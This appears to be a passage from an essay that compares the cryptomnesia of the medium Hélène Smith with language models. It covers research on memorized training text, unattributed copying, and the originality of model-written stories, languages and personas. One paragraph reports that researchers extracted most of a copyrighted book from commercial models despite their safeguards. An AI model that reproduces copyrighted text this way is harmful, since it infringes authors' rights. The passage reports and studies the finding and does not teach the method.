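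In the chatbot study, Zindulka and colleagues estimated that after a week participants recognized 86 per cent of their solutions but really remembered the source of the idea in only 39 per cent of those cases. Recognizing a sentence is much easier than producing it, however. In the second experiment on invented words, students saw 36 unfamiliar words for five seconds each. A few minutes later, even with the English words as cues, they recalled only about 2 per cent. A name like *Sivrouka* would have been just as unfamiliar to a Geneva schoolgirl, so she would probably not have remembered it after one quick look at de Marlès. She might have if she had read the passage several times or found it exciting.

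Outside the laboratory, people can borrow unknowingly after a much longer delay. As a girl, Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, published a story called "The Frost King" that closely resembled a fairy tale by Margaret Canby. Someone had communicated the tale to her about four years earlier, and the usual explanation is that she had forgotten it.

But Keller had retained a story, and stories last better in memory than unfamiliar names. Marsh and colleagues point out that people forget the exact form of words far sooner than their meaning. Smith's account matched de Marlès's mostly in the names and the date. His two short passages contained little story for her to remember, so the lack of a shared plot is not evidence against a forgotten source. The accuracy of the names suggests that she had seen or heard them repeatedly, or not very long before Leopold spelled them out in 1895.

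## Language models that repeat their training text without saying so

No one has shown that Smith ever came across de Marlès's two passages. Researchers can sometimes check whether a language model was trained on a particular passage, because the developers of some models have published all the text they used for training. They can then pick a passage they know was in the training data and see whether the model reproduces it.

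Cryptomnesia requires exposure to material, later reproduction of it, and failure to recognize its source. Researchers have measured the first two in language models many times. The third is harder to apply to a program, but without it, regurgitation (the appearance of memorized training text in a model's output) only resembles cryptomnesia.

### Completing a passage

A language model has memorized a piece of training text if it has stored the text in a form it can reproduce. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a passage and compare its continuation with the original. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines this test in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes one at a time. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain some *k* tokens followed directly by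 *s*, and the model produces *s* when it receives those *k* tokens and always picks the most likely next token. For example, if the training data include "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

Only exact matches of 50 tokens, or about 25 words, counted as memorized. By this standard, a model with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had memorized at least 1 per cent of its training data. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, a tenfold increase in model size raised the memorized share by about 19 percentage points. Models were also more likely to reproduce a passage if it occurred more often in the training data or if they were given a longer opening. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the sampled passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65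 per cent when given 450.

These models are now old and small, but the study's control is still useful. A model could complete some passages, such as a list of consecutive numbers, simply because they are easy to predict. The researchers therefore gave the same openings to GPT-2, an earlier model trained on a different collection of text. It completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a model of similar size trained on them. GPT-2 corresponds to the students in the word-invention experiments who saw no examples.

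The effect of context also means that a failed test proves little, because a model that does not reproduce a text from a short opening may do so from a longer one. People's memories depend on cues too, so Smith might have retained the prince's name even if she could not recall de Marlès's book when Flournoy named it.

### The comparison Flournoy could not make

A model that completes a well-known prayer may have learned it from any of a thousand documents. To find out what a single document contributes, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compared models that had trained on it with models that had not:

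mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* in *S*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* not in *S*]

Here *x* is a document, *S* is a random selection from the training data, and *A*(*S*) is the model trained on *S*. *M* is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the true tokens before each one. E is the average over many selections. If models that trained on a document correctly predict 90 per cent of its tokens and models that did not predict 40 per cent, the document scores 0.5.

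Flournoy could not have run this test, because he would have needed several hundred copies of Smith, identical except that only some had come across the passages in de Marlès. He would then have had to count how many in each group mentioned Sivrouka.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. An old news report written all in capitals scored 0.65, and an ordinary report about a suspended Texas pupil scored 0.28. A notice about share options, which a website had published repeatedly with different company names, scored only 0.04.

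A model may still be able to reproduce a text with such a low score, because removing one copy makes little difference when near-copies remain. For Smith, the engraving of Cagliostro and Marie Antoinette would probably score low for the same reason, while de Marlès's passages would score high if she had come across the prince nowhere else. Very difficult texts also score low, because even models trained on them predict them badly.

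The method is too expensive for the largest models because it would require training hundreds of them for a test. Most recent figures therefore come from the simpler method of having a model complete a passage, with other controls in place of retraining.

### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 1 in 1,000. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even a model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each token right would get all 50 right only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

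The results for Llama 3.1 70B, a model released by Meta in 2024, varied enormously from book to book.

| Book | Share of the text memorized |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | About 96% |
| *The Alchemist* | About 49% |
| *Beloved* | About 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Under 0.4% |

For most of the 200 books, the figure was below 2 per cent. Models also differed on the same book. Two others of about the same size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorized about 4 and 6 per cent of *The Alchemist*. The figure for *Harry Potter* falls to 43 per cent if a passage counts only when the model is more likely than not to produce it. Still, the researchers got Llama to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

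They checked these results with books the models could not have memorized. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama was trained, no passage reached a trillionth of the threshold except the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates on Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 completed passages in only four places, including quotations from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech that were probably in its training data from other sources.

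Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, but these do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. In single runs, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the same *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. The figures also do not cover the newer models that have since replaced these four. Most attempts on other books recovered 10 per cent or less.

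In these experiments, the researchers chose a book and asked the model for the text. The results show that a model can store a book, but they are poor examples of cryptomnesia because the source was known from the start, not forgotten.

When a model reproduces a text, we have stronger grounds than Flournoy had with Smith to infer that the text was stored. Cooper and colleagues quote an earlier remark that a model is not a "magical portal" to a parallel universe, so any text that it can reproduce at such length must be in its parameters. Spiritists did not accept that Smith's texts had to come from her memory, since they thought she could receive them from outside. A German court has accepted that models store the texts they reproduce. Ahmed and colleagues report that in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court found that memorized works can be infringing copies inside the model as well as in its output.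 The case was under appeal in January 2026.

### Copying that nobody asked for

Regurgitation looks more like cryptomnesia when a user wants something new. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave models from four companies 3,696 ordinary requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Rwanda. They then searched a very large collection of web pages for exact matches of at least 50 characters with the answers. Matching text made up from about 7 per cent of the answers for Google's Gemini models to just over 15 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Records of real conversations with somewhat older models gave similar rates.

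Fifty characters is only about nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases that nobody would call plagiarism. About 2.5 per cent of the answers contained a matching run of 100 characters, and about 1 in 10,000 contained one of 1,000 characters. But the search must have missed some copying, because the web collection stopped in March 2022 and was only a substitute for the companies' unpublished training data.

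Explanatory writing contained three to ten times as much matching text as creative writing, and encyclopedia entries averaged over 27 per cent. Asking a model to be creative reduced the average, but models still occasionally copied long passages.

People writing stories and explanations for the same prompts copied less, and the typical human text contained no match. Film reviews were an exception, because a few reviewers had plagiarized so much that the human average came to over 7 per cent. The researchers also asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after the end of their training data. The rate of matching text was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that stock journalistic phrases account for only part of the overlap. This is a rough version of Zhang and colleagues' comparison, without retraining.

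### Tracing a passage to its source

When the training data are public, researchers can search them for a passage from a model's output. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) describes such searches in the Pile, a public collection used to train several models. A sequence has low perplexity when the model assigns its words a high probability. If such a sequence has only one or two matches, a researcher can open each matching document and compare the surrounding text, as Flournoy did when he found Sivrouka.

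One output in the same study just repeated sentences from the user's prompt over and over. Aerni and colleagues also allowed for this by discounting words that the user had supplied. Flournoy faced a similar problem with the sitters' remarks. A researcher can usually keep the complete prompt, but the séance minutes recorded only some of what the sitters said.

A search for exact words misses paraphrases, and a match does not show that the model needed the matching document. The phrase might have come from another copy, or the model might have assembled it from common patterns in English. Zhang and colleagues therefore extended their method to measure how much training on one document changes a model's performance on a different text, which can be one that a model generated. This comes closer to identifying a source, but it again requires hundreds of models.

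*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) points out that users without access to the training data have no reliable way to tell whether a passage paraphrases one source, combines a few, or draws on many. Flournoy had the same problem with most of what Smith said.

### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

An exact copy can arise in different ways. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the passages that the Pythia models had memorized from the Pile, their training data, into three categories. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They took the category names from everyday descriptions of human memory. For each category, the last column of the table adds the closest material from Smith's séances.

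| Kind | Rule for sorting | Typical text | Closest material from Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | The training data contain many copies (a count of at least six) | Bible verses, software licences | The legal formula in the dead priest's certificate |
| Reconstruction | The text repeats itself or counts upwards in a regular way | Numbered lists, chapter indexes | Martian sentences built on French patterns |
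| Recollection | Neither of these | Rarer passages | Sivrouka, his fortress and the date 1401; the four Arabic words |

Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every model size. The share of recollection rose from 4.5 per cent in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 11.3 per cent in the largest, with 12 billion. Larger models were therefore disproportionately better at retaining text that appeared only a few times in their training data.

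Reconstruction differs from cryptomnesia because it may not involve a forgotten source. A model that has learned to count can complete a numbered list that was never in its training data. This possibility weakens one of Flournoy's cases. The word *soussigné* in the priest's certificate suggested that Smith had seen one of his papers, but anyone familiar with French certificates could have supplied the word without seeing his.

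Martian fits Prashanth and colleagues' category of reconstruction only loosely, because they counted only exact copies of existing text and Smith applied French patterns to sentences nobody had written. Most of the material in her three romances falls outside their scheme because it isn't an exact copy either.

The distinction between recollection and recitation depends on how often the model encountered the text, and nobody knows how often Smith encountered the name Sivrouka. Its rarity in print suggests recollection, but if she encountered it repeatedly, recitation would be the better description.

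The boundary is uncertain even with complete records. Many of the passages classed as recollection were legal or religious texts, which we would expect to be common. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized small differences between versions of the same text, such as two translations of a prayer.

### Can a model recognize what it repeats?

Loterre's *cryptomnesia* entry quotes Brown and Murphy's 1989 definition, under which a person who shows cryptomnesia produces something old "with the belief" that it is original. Smith had a different mistaken belief about the source of her material, which she thought came from spirits. It is unclear whether a model has any belief about the source of a paragraph when it produces one.

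On one view, a model that regurgitates its training text without naming the source is working normally. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each passage a little better, and millions of passages affect the same parameters. The procedure doesn't record which document a passage came from or when it was used in training. The model also lacks the surrounding details that help people place a memory. On this view, it can't forget its sources because it never had a record of them. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* similarly treats misattribution as part of how models generate text.

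Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, apply the psychological term "source amnesia" to models. They asked Llama 2 7B to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then to cite a source for its description. It cited and summarized an article that does not exist. This is a single example from a small, old model, and "amnesia" is a doubtful name for it. The description may have had no particular source, and nothing suggests that the model had ever stored one and lost it. The exchange more closely resembles the case of Kampman's hypnotized students, who might have imagined a forgotten book because he asked them for one.

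Language models can learn something about their sources, because documents often contain their own titles and authors. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) asked the model Tulu 3 8B for the openings of well-known books and poems, identified by title and author. It gave a largely accurate text 28 per cent of the time, so it had learned to connect some titles to the words that follow them. The test did not measure whether the model could identify a title from the words, which it would need to do to recognize a borrowed passage.

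Their main experiment is better evidence that recognition could fail. They collected 16,000 passages that a model had memorized, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. In one version, they also trained it to follow instructions allowing or forbidding copying. The table gives the results for Tulu. The first two columns show how often Tulu largely reproduced a passage when given its opening, the third shows the share of its creative writing made up of eleven-word runs found in the Pile, and the last shows how often it produced a famous text on request.

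| Model and instruction | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Famous texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no instruction | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Original, told not to copy | 16.0% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| Retrained, copying forbidden | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Retrained, copying allowed | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

The instruction alone had almost no effect on the original model's creative writing, but it cut the reproduction of famous texts by more than a third, possibly because a request for a famous text names the source. The model can then follow the instruction without detecting that it is copying, which it would have to do when writing a new story.

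After retraining, the instruction had a much larger effect, and the model could still produce famous texts when copying was allowed. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can internally distinguish memorized passages from paraphrases. Another result supports this conclusion. When they retrained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on memorized web passages, its copying from books fell from 15.6 to 1.6 per cent, although the retraining included none of the test passages. Retraining on randomly chosen passages reduced copying only to 12.6 per cent. The model had apparently learned to recognize something that memorized passages have in common.

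That common feature may be high probability rather than information about a source. A model usually gives memorized text an unusually high probability, and the retraining may have taught it to avoid such text. This would resemble Marsh and Bower's theory that people judge a source by the strength of the memory. High probability is also an imperfect sign of memorization. A list of consecutive numbers is highly predictable even if it was not in the model's training data, and Prashanth and colleagues found that perplexity no longer separated memorized from unmemorized passages once the training data contained many copies of them.

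Direct questions exposed most of the unrecognized borrowing in Marsh, Landau and Hicks's experiments. A similar test for a model would mix passages it is known to reproduce with equally predictable passages absent from its training data, and ask which ones were in that data. Researchers would also need to ask a second model trained without any of the passages. If both gave the same answers, the first model's answers would reflect how familiar or polished the passages sound rather than its training on them.

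On present evidence, a model can contain a usable signal that a passage is memorized and still reproduce the passage when asked for something new. This is a failure of recognition only in a weak sense, because the experiments do not show that the model could have named the source or that it took the passage for its own.

### The author who never read the source

In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine researchers who ask a chatbot to help with an essay. It gives them a paragraph whose argument closely follows an obscure paper from 1975. The chatbot does not mention the paper and the researchers have never heard of it, so they publish the argument as their own. Earp and colleagues call this "AI-mediated cryptomnesia", although the researchers who misattribute the argument never knew its source and so could not have forgotten it.

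They compare it with getting the idea from a senior colleague who read the paper decades ago and has forgotten it. The colleague's lapse is ordinary forgetting, and the researchers unknowingly use the idea without crediting its source. Smith's vision of the double wedding in Flournoy's family may have arisen similarly, if her mother had told her of it in childhood, except that Smith herself would have forgotten hearing the story. With the chatbot, the model was exposed to the paper in training, while the researchers hold the mistaken belief. No single memory has failed, so calling this cryptomnesia stretches the term's usual meaning.

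It also assumes that the 1975 paper influenced the paragraph. Earp and colleagues admit that a model might have arrived at the same idea even if nobody had written the paper, especially if few people quoted it. They think influence is more likely for a well-known work in a small field, and nearly certain for the Bible. Only a comparison with models trained without the obscure paper could show whether it influenced the paragraph, and a researcher reading the finished paragraph cannot make that comparison.

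The researchers, who never knew of the 1975 paper, may also forget that the idea came from a chatbot. Participants in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues often claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own within a week. Keeping a record of the conversation would prevent that mistake, but the 1975 paper would still get no credit, because only the chatbot would appear in the record.

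## New characters and new languages produced by language models

Most of what a language model writes matches no document word for word. Smith's Martian did not either, yet Flournoy showed that its grammar was French. A model's new character or language may likewise be old material in a new form, which a search for copied wording would miss.

### Counting new word sequences

Researchers often measure novelty by dividing a text into overlapping sequences of *n* words and counting those that do not occur in the training data:

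novelty = sequences absent from the training data ÷ all sequences in the text

If a model trained on the sentence "The prince rode to the fortress" writes "The captain rode to the harbour", two of the five two-word sequences, "rode to" and "to the", are old, so the new sentence counts as 60 per cent new. Measured by four-word sequences, it counts as 100 per cent new, although the model has only replaced two nouns. The count would also fail for relexification, which replaces a language's words but keeps its grammar. Almost every word of Smith's text 37 would count as new when compared with a library of French books.

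McCoy and colleagues made counts like these in 2021. Lee, Le and colleagues report in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2023) that McCoy's team found copied passages of 1,000 words but concluded that models could also build new content out of familiar parts. Lee and colleagues objected that McCoy's team had not compared this new content with the training text, so it might still paraphrase something there. They made the comparison for GPT-2 and found three kinds of copying: exact wording, the same statement in other words, and the same idea in a longer or shorter version. Copied ideas are the hardest to find. Their program detected only 41 and 30 per cent of them in two collections of known cases, and in a sample the researchers checked by hand, only 62 per cent of its idea matches were right.

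More recent counts differ on whether models are less original than people. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, describe two from 2025. Lu and colleagues found that professional authors scored 66.2 per cent higher than models, and that the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made models less original. Padmakumar and colleagues used a similar count and found that this training raised novelty above the human average. Both results may be right, because professional authors are a harder standard than average writers and the two teams counted slightly different sequences. Neither count would detect an old plot retold in new words.

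### The same plots and names

Models can retell an old plot in new words when asked. For *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition in judging how similar stories are, the organizers had models rewrite a story, keeping the events and their order but changing the names, places and details of setting.

Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, looked for the same thing in stories whose prompts had not asked for it. Five models wrote stories on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. The researchers trained another program to guess the nationality from the story, and it was nearly always right about the stories by GPT-4o Mini. They then removed the words most closely associated with each nationality, such as names and sports. Once they had removed 9 to 17 per cent of the vocabulary, depending on the model, the program did no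 better than chance. Much of what remained was stock phrasing. Stories for all 193 nationalities included the words "there lived a young boy named", followed by a name such as Timmy for Americans or Arjun for Indians.

This is the closest parallel to Martian in the research on fiction, but it is weaker than it looks. The guessing program was trained on complete stories, so it may have relied on the names and never learned to use subtler differences in plot. Even without the national words, stories for the same nationality resembled each other slightly more than stories for different ones. The stories also shared little exact wording, whereas Martian follows French in nearly every sentence. For GPT-4o Mini, the average overlap in four-word sequences between stories on the same topic rose only from 1.6 to 2.1 per cent when the national words were removed.

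Thennal and Hatzel compared plots more directly. They took 44 writing prompts from an online forum, along with short stories that amateur writers had posted in reply. They then had ten models write stories for the same prompts. Human readers saw one story and chose which of two others had the more similar plot.

| Story to match | The two candidates | Readers chose the model's story |
|---|---|---|
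| By a model | One by a person, one by a different model | 91.1% (28 comparisons) |
| By a model | One by a person, one by the same model | 100% (7 comparisons) |
| By a person | One by another person, one by a model | 72.7% (11 comparisons) |

The most surprising result is in the last row. People's stories were usually closer to a model's story than to each other, as would happen if the models' plots fell near the middle of the human range. This result comes from only eleven comparisons, but a much larger automatic comparison gave a similar one, in which the other person's story was closer only 30.8 per cent of the time. The automatic method used language models to summarize the plots, and it matched the human readers' choices 82 per cent of the time.

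The comparison also favours people because the human stories came from many writers, while two stories by one model effectively have the same author. This cannot explain why stories by models from different companies were also similar, but those models may have been trained on much of the same text. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that the most popular Chinese models produced similar plots, in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. Many human adventure stories follow the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that models' stories are more alike than people's.

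In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four current models simple requests such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of eleven words, including *Elias*, *Mara*, *keeper* and *lighthouse*, appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories, and more than half of the stories had a lighthouse. Requests without details do little to make the stories vary, but Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex requests.

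### Languages on request

Invented languages allow a stricter comparison with Smith, because linguists can examine their sounds, words and grammar separately. In *ConlangCrafter*, Alper, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) had models build languages in stages, first the sounds, then the grammar, then the vocabulary. For the sounds and the grammar, the model wrote a checklist of ten features with five options each, and a random number generator picked the options. The model then searched its description for contradictions, corrected them, and translated ten sentences such as "The big dog is sleeping". For comparison, the researchers asked for a complete language in a single prompt.

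They scored variety with 16 basic features, including word order, tone and the number of vowels. For each pair of languages, they calculated the share of features that differed, then averaged over all pairs.

| Languages | Average share of features that differ |
|---|---|
| Built by a model from a single prompt | 25–35% |
| 1,874 natural languages | 43% |
| Built by a model with the full procedure | 56–60% |

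With a single prompt, the models' languages were more alike than real languages are. The score compares the invented languages only with each other, so it does not measure how closely they resembled English. The models were capable of more variety. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, dividing the work into stages raised the score from 26 to 52 per cent, and the random numbers added only another 8 points.

The translations often broke the rules of the invented languages. Another model checked each translation against the description of its language and accepted 38 to 54 per cent of those from the full procedure, compared with 21 to 32 per cent from the single prompt. Two linguists rated the translations for one model's languages and agreed fairly well with the automatic verdicts, although they could see those verdicts as they worked. A model that invents an unfamiliar grammar has to follow rules it has only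 just written. Smith took Martian's grammar from French, which she already spoke without mistakes, so Martian was probably more regular than most of these languages.

*Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025) tests how accurately language models can apply a given grammar to English sentences. Its system, IASC, has a model change a sentence one grammatical feature at a time. Taguchi and Sproat gave six models 45 sentences and nine grammars, eight inspired by real languages such as Welsh and Turkish and one deliberately strange. A linguist prepared the correct answer for each sentence in each grammar, 405 in all. To get the error rate for word order, they divided the number of corrections an answer needed by the length of the correct answer, counting the move of a whole group of words as one correction. They scored the prefixes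 and endings separately and averaged the two rates.

When the prompt included four worked examples, the average error was about 15 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Across the models, the Welsh-like grammar was the easiest, with an average error of 28 per cent, and the strange one was the hardest, at 85 per cent. Models made fewer word-order mistakes with orders that are common among the world's languages, though the link was weak. Three models made no word-order mistakes in the Welsh-like and Arabic-like grammars, which put the verb first, so the models were not simply using English word order. These models are no longer the strongest available, and Taguchi and Sproat expected later ones to do better.

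The models also kept smaller details of English. In the strange grammar, a prefix on "park" expresses "in", so "The children played in the park" needs no separate word for it. All six models included one, even with the worked examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the best answer, with the words in the right order and the right prefix on "park", but added "in" after it. This extra word resembles the unneeded *m* from French in Smith's *bérimir m hed*.

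Taguchi and Sproat noticed other traces of English, such as the "do" in "do not see" and word-for-word versions of English expressions. Thrlangai, one of their invented languages, puts the object before the subject, unlike English, but still translates "climate change" word for word as *Chacho shitho*. They attributed such traces to their method, which translates from English step by step. Smith was probably translating too, from French sentences. If so, the method of translation may explain the traces in both cases, whatever the translator's state of mind.

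| Level | Smith's Martian | Languages built by models |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds | French sounds only, with more high vowels | Clicks, tones and other features foreign to English; mostly one-syllable words unless the prompts prevent it |
| Words | Mostly new, one for each French word | New, but sometimes one for each word of an English expression |
| Word order | French | Different orders on request, with fewer mistakes in common ones |
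| Small grammatical details | French leftovers, such as the *m* | English leftovers, such as the "in" |

The likeness is therefore good for small grammatical details, partial for words, and poor for sounds and word order. An older result is only weak evidence for it. According to Taguchi and Sproat, Diamond found in 2023 that words in languages made by ChatGPT followed broadly the same frequency pattern as words in their English translations. Relexified English would have this pattern, but natural languages also resemble each other in this way.

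The strongest evidence against treating models as relexifiers comes from tasks where familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages with rare or unheard-of rules to GPT-4o and several openly available models, without giving examples of the desired output. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Familiar patterns still strongly affected what the models wrote in these first results. Smith did much worse when she tried to move away from French, since the words of ultra-Martian have no intelligible order. However, she received only objections, while the models were given rules to follow, so the study does not show that a model would invent such rules unprompted.

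### Where a persona comes from

Most of this evidence concerns things a model makes, but a persona is the character in which it speaks. On one account, that character comes from the training text. To predict the next words of a novel, an interview or a forum argument, a model needs to infer who is speaking and how that person would continue, so it learns to imitate many kinds of speaker. Developers then train it on sample answers and reward the answers they prefer, until it normally speaks in one manner, usually that of a helpful assistant. On this account, the assistant is a character from the training text, or a blend of several, that later training has selected and made more consistent.

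The simplest form of this account predicts that the most common characters in the training text will also be the most common in the output. Hamilton and Mimno could check this for characters in stories because one of their four models, OLMo, has public training data. They counted occurrences of the name *Elias* per million words.

| Text | *Elias* per million words |
|---|---|
| Contemporary English novels | 2.7 |
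| Fiction in OLMo's original training data | 4.0 |
| Fiction in OLMo's later training data | 52.7 |
| Stories written by the four models | 2,428 |

The prediction fails badly, since only about 3,000 of the 78,958 stories in the later training data contained any of the eleven favourite words. The share containing one rose from 3.0 per cent of the stories used as sample answers to 10.9 per cent of those in the last stage, where the model learns from rewards, but this was still far below the 88.3 per cent in the models' own stories. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that later training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, and that a lighthouse keeper is a safe choice, but they have not tested this. The other three models' training data are not public, so nobody can say whether *Elias* was equally rare there.

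Later training can thus make a rare character dominant without supplying most of the material. This gives the account some support, provided the account allows for selection as well as imitation. The support is indirect because Elias is a character in a story, not the voice in which a chatbot describes itself. Developers often write a description of how that voice should behave and train the model to match it, so they deliberately choose part of the chatbot's persona. By contrast, nobody in Geneva wrote a description of Astané for Smith to follow.

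The user's prompt also shapes the invented language. One of Alper and colleagues' prompts asked for the language of an alien species related to the octopus, with colours and gestures in place of consonants and vowels. The model produced units it called "chromemes", with codes for warm and cool colours and for pulsating light, and gestures that included curling tentacles. It added these details to the user's idea, much as Smith supplied the carriages without horses when Lemaître wished to know about other planets. Unlike Flournoy, a researcher studying a model can test the prompt's effect by running the same request a hundred times with the octopus and a hundred times without it.

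This responsiveness has limits. When Thennal and Hatzel told models what to avoid, or made the models' word choice more random, the plots stayed nearly as similar to one another as before. In Bhatt and colleagues' experiment, changing the nationality reliably changed the names but apparently much less of the story. Similarly, Smith responded to Flournoy by adding a second language but left the French grammar of the first unchanged.

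The persona account lacks an equivalent of the unneeded *m*, a detail that is useless in the new character but made sense in the old one. If a chatbot said that it was looking forward to lunch, the remark would be a good candidate, because a program does not eat and people often write such things. But it would show only that the persona came from human writing in general. To trace the persona to a particular character or kind of text, researchers would have to train models with and without that text and compare the resulting personas.

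### Does all invention recombine?

A model also has far more to draw on than Smith, who spoke one language fluently and knew some German. For *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected over 21 million pairs of sentences in English and 21 existing invented languages, mostly from public collections and websites. All but about 430,000 of the pairs were in Esperanto. Models are also trained on descriptions of many natural grammars, so a model that builds a language with clicks and the verb first need not have invented either feature. This breadth explains why a model's languages can look less like English than Martian looks like French, but it also makes their sources much harder to identify. Flournoy had one obvious language to compare with Martian, while a model's word order could come from Welsh, Klingon or a textbook.

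Jeong and colleagues' translation tests suggest that models rely on familiar vocabulary when it is available. The openly available models averaged 35.2 out of 100 when translating into English from languages with borrowed words, such as Interlingua, but only 14.5 from languages with words made from scratch. Scores for Volapük were low even though its words are borrowed, probably because its inventor altered them so heavily. But these tests measure how well models understand languages that people invented, so they are weak evidence of how a model makes up its own words.

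A more basic objection is that people also recombine what they already know. Most novelists base characters on people they have known or read about, and Ward's participants gave their alien animals eyes and legs. Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* that participants in artificial-language experiments cannot escape the influence of the languages they already speak. If every inventor reuses old structures, finding one in a chatbot's persona does not show that the persona was made the way Smith's Martians were.

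The objection is right about recombination, but its degree can still differ. In Thennal and Hatzel's study, human writers produced more varied plots than models given the same prompts, and Smith's close reuse of one language's grammar would be unusual among people who invent languages. Measuring these differences requires a comparison group. For a model's persona, a fair group would be characters that one human writer improvised in conversation, at similar length and in answer to the same questions. If readers could trace the writer's characters to familiar types as easily as the model's, the likeness to Smith would not be evidence of anything specific to language models.
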